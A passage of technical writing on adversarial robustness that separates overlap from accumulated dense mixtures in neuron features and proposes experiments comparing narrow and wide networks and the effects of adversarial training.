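Overlap and accumulation can occur in the same network. Suppose two million random directions share a million dimensions, and a neuron devoted to one of them has also picked up a mixture of 0.000145 per direction. Its response to any other direction then includes an overlap of about 0.001, which is seven times larger than the mixture and as often negative as positive. Multiplying each response by the sign of that direction's effect on the label and averaging over all two million cancels most of the overlap, leaving less than 0.000001, while the mixture still contributes 0.000145.

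The component along the label direction is therefore a good measure of accumulation if the dictionary is known. It would be less reliable if training placed features with the same effect on the label close together, because their overlaps would no longer cancel. An orthogonal dictionary avoids this problem.

A small experiment could test whether overlap is the only cause of dense mixtures by training two networks, one with 200 hidden neurons and one with 5,000. The inputs could use 1,000 orthogonal directions, with about 15 active in each input, and gradient descent could set the thresholds that Allen-Zhu and Li raise by hand. With hidden constants set to 1, their theory predicts that a clean-trained neuron has a cosine of about 0.4 with the label direction, compared with about 0.03 for a pure neuron. If overlap is the only cause, the cosine in the wide network should be near 0.03, and the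 network should be about as robust as one built from pure features. If mixtures accumulate during training, the cosine should be near 0.4 even though the wide network has more neurons than directions.

One could then subtract the label direction from every neuron by hand and attack both networks again. Any robustness the wide network gained would come from removing the mixture, and any weakness that remained only in the narrow network would probably be due to overlap.

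The same data could show whether adversarial training drops features or corrects them. An experimenter would make some of the directions much weaker than the training radius, leave the others well above it, and count how many of each the network still detected after adversarial training. Elimadi's results suggest that the network would stop detecting the weak directions, while Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem suggests that it would still detect the strong ones and remove only the dense mixtures from their features.
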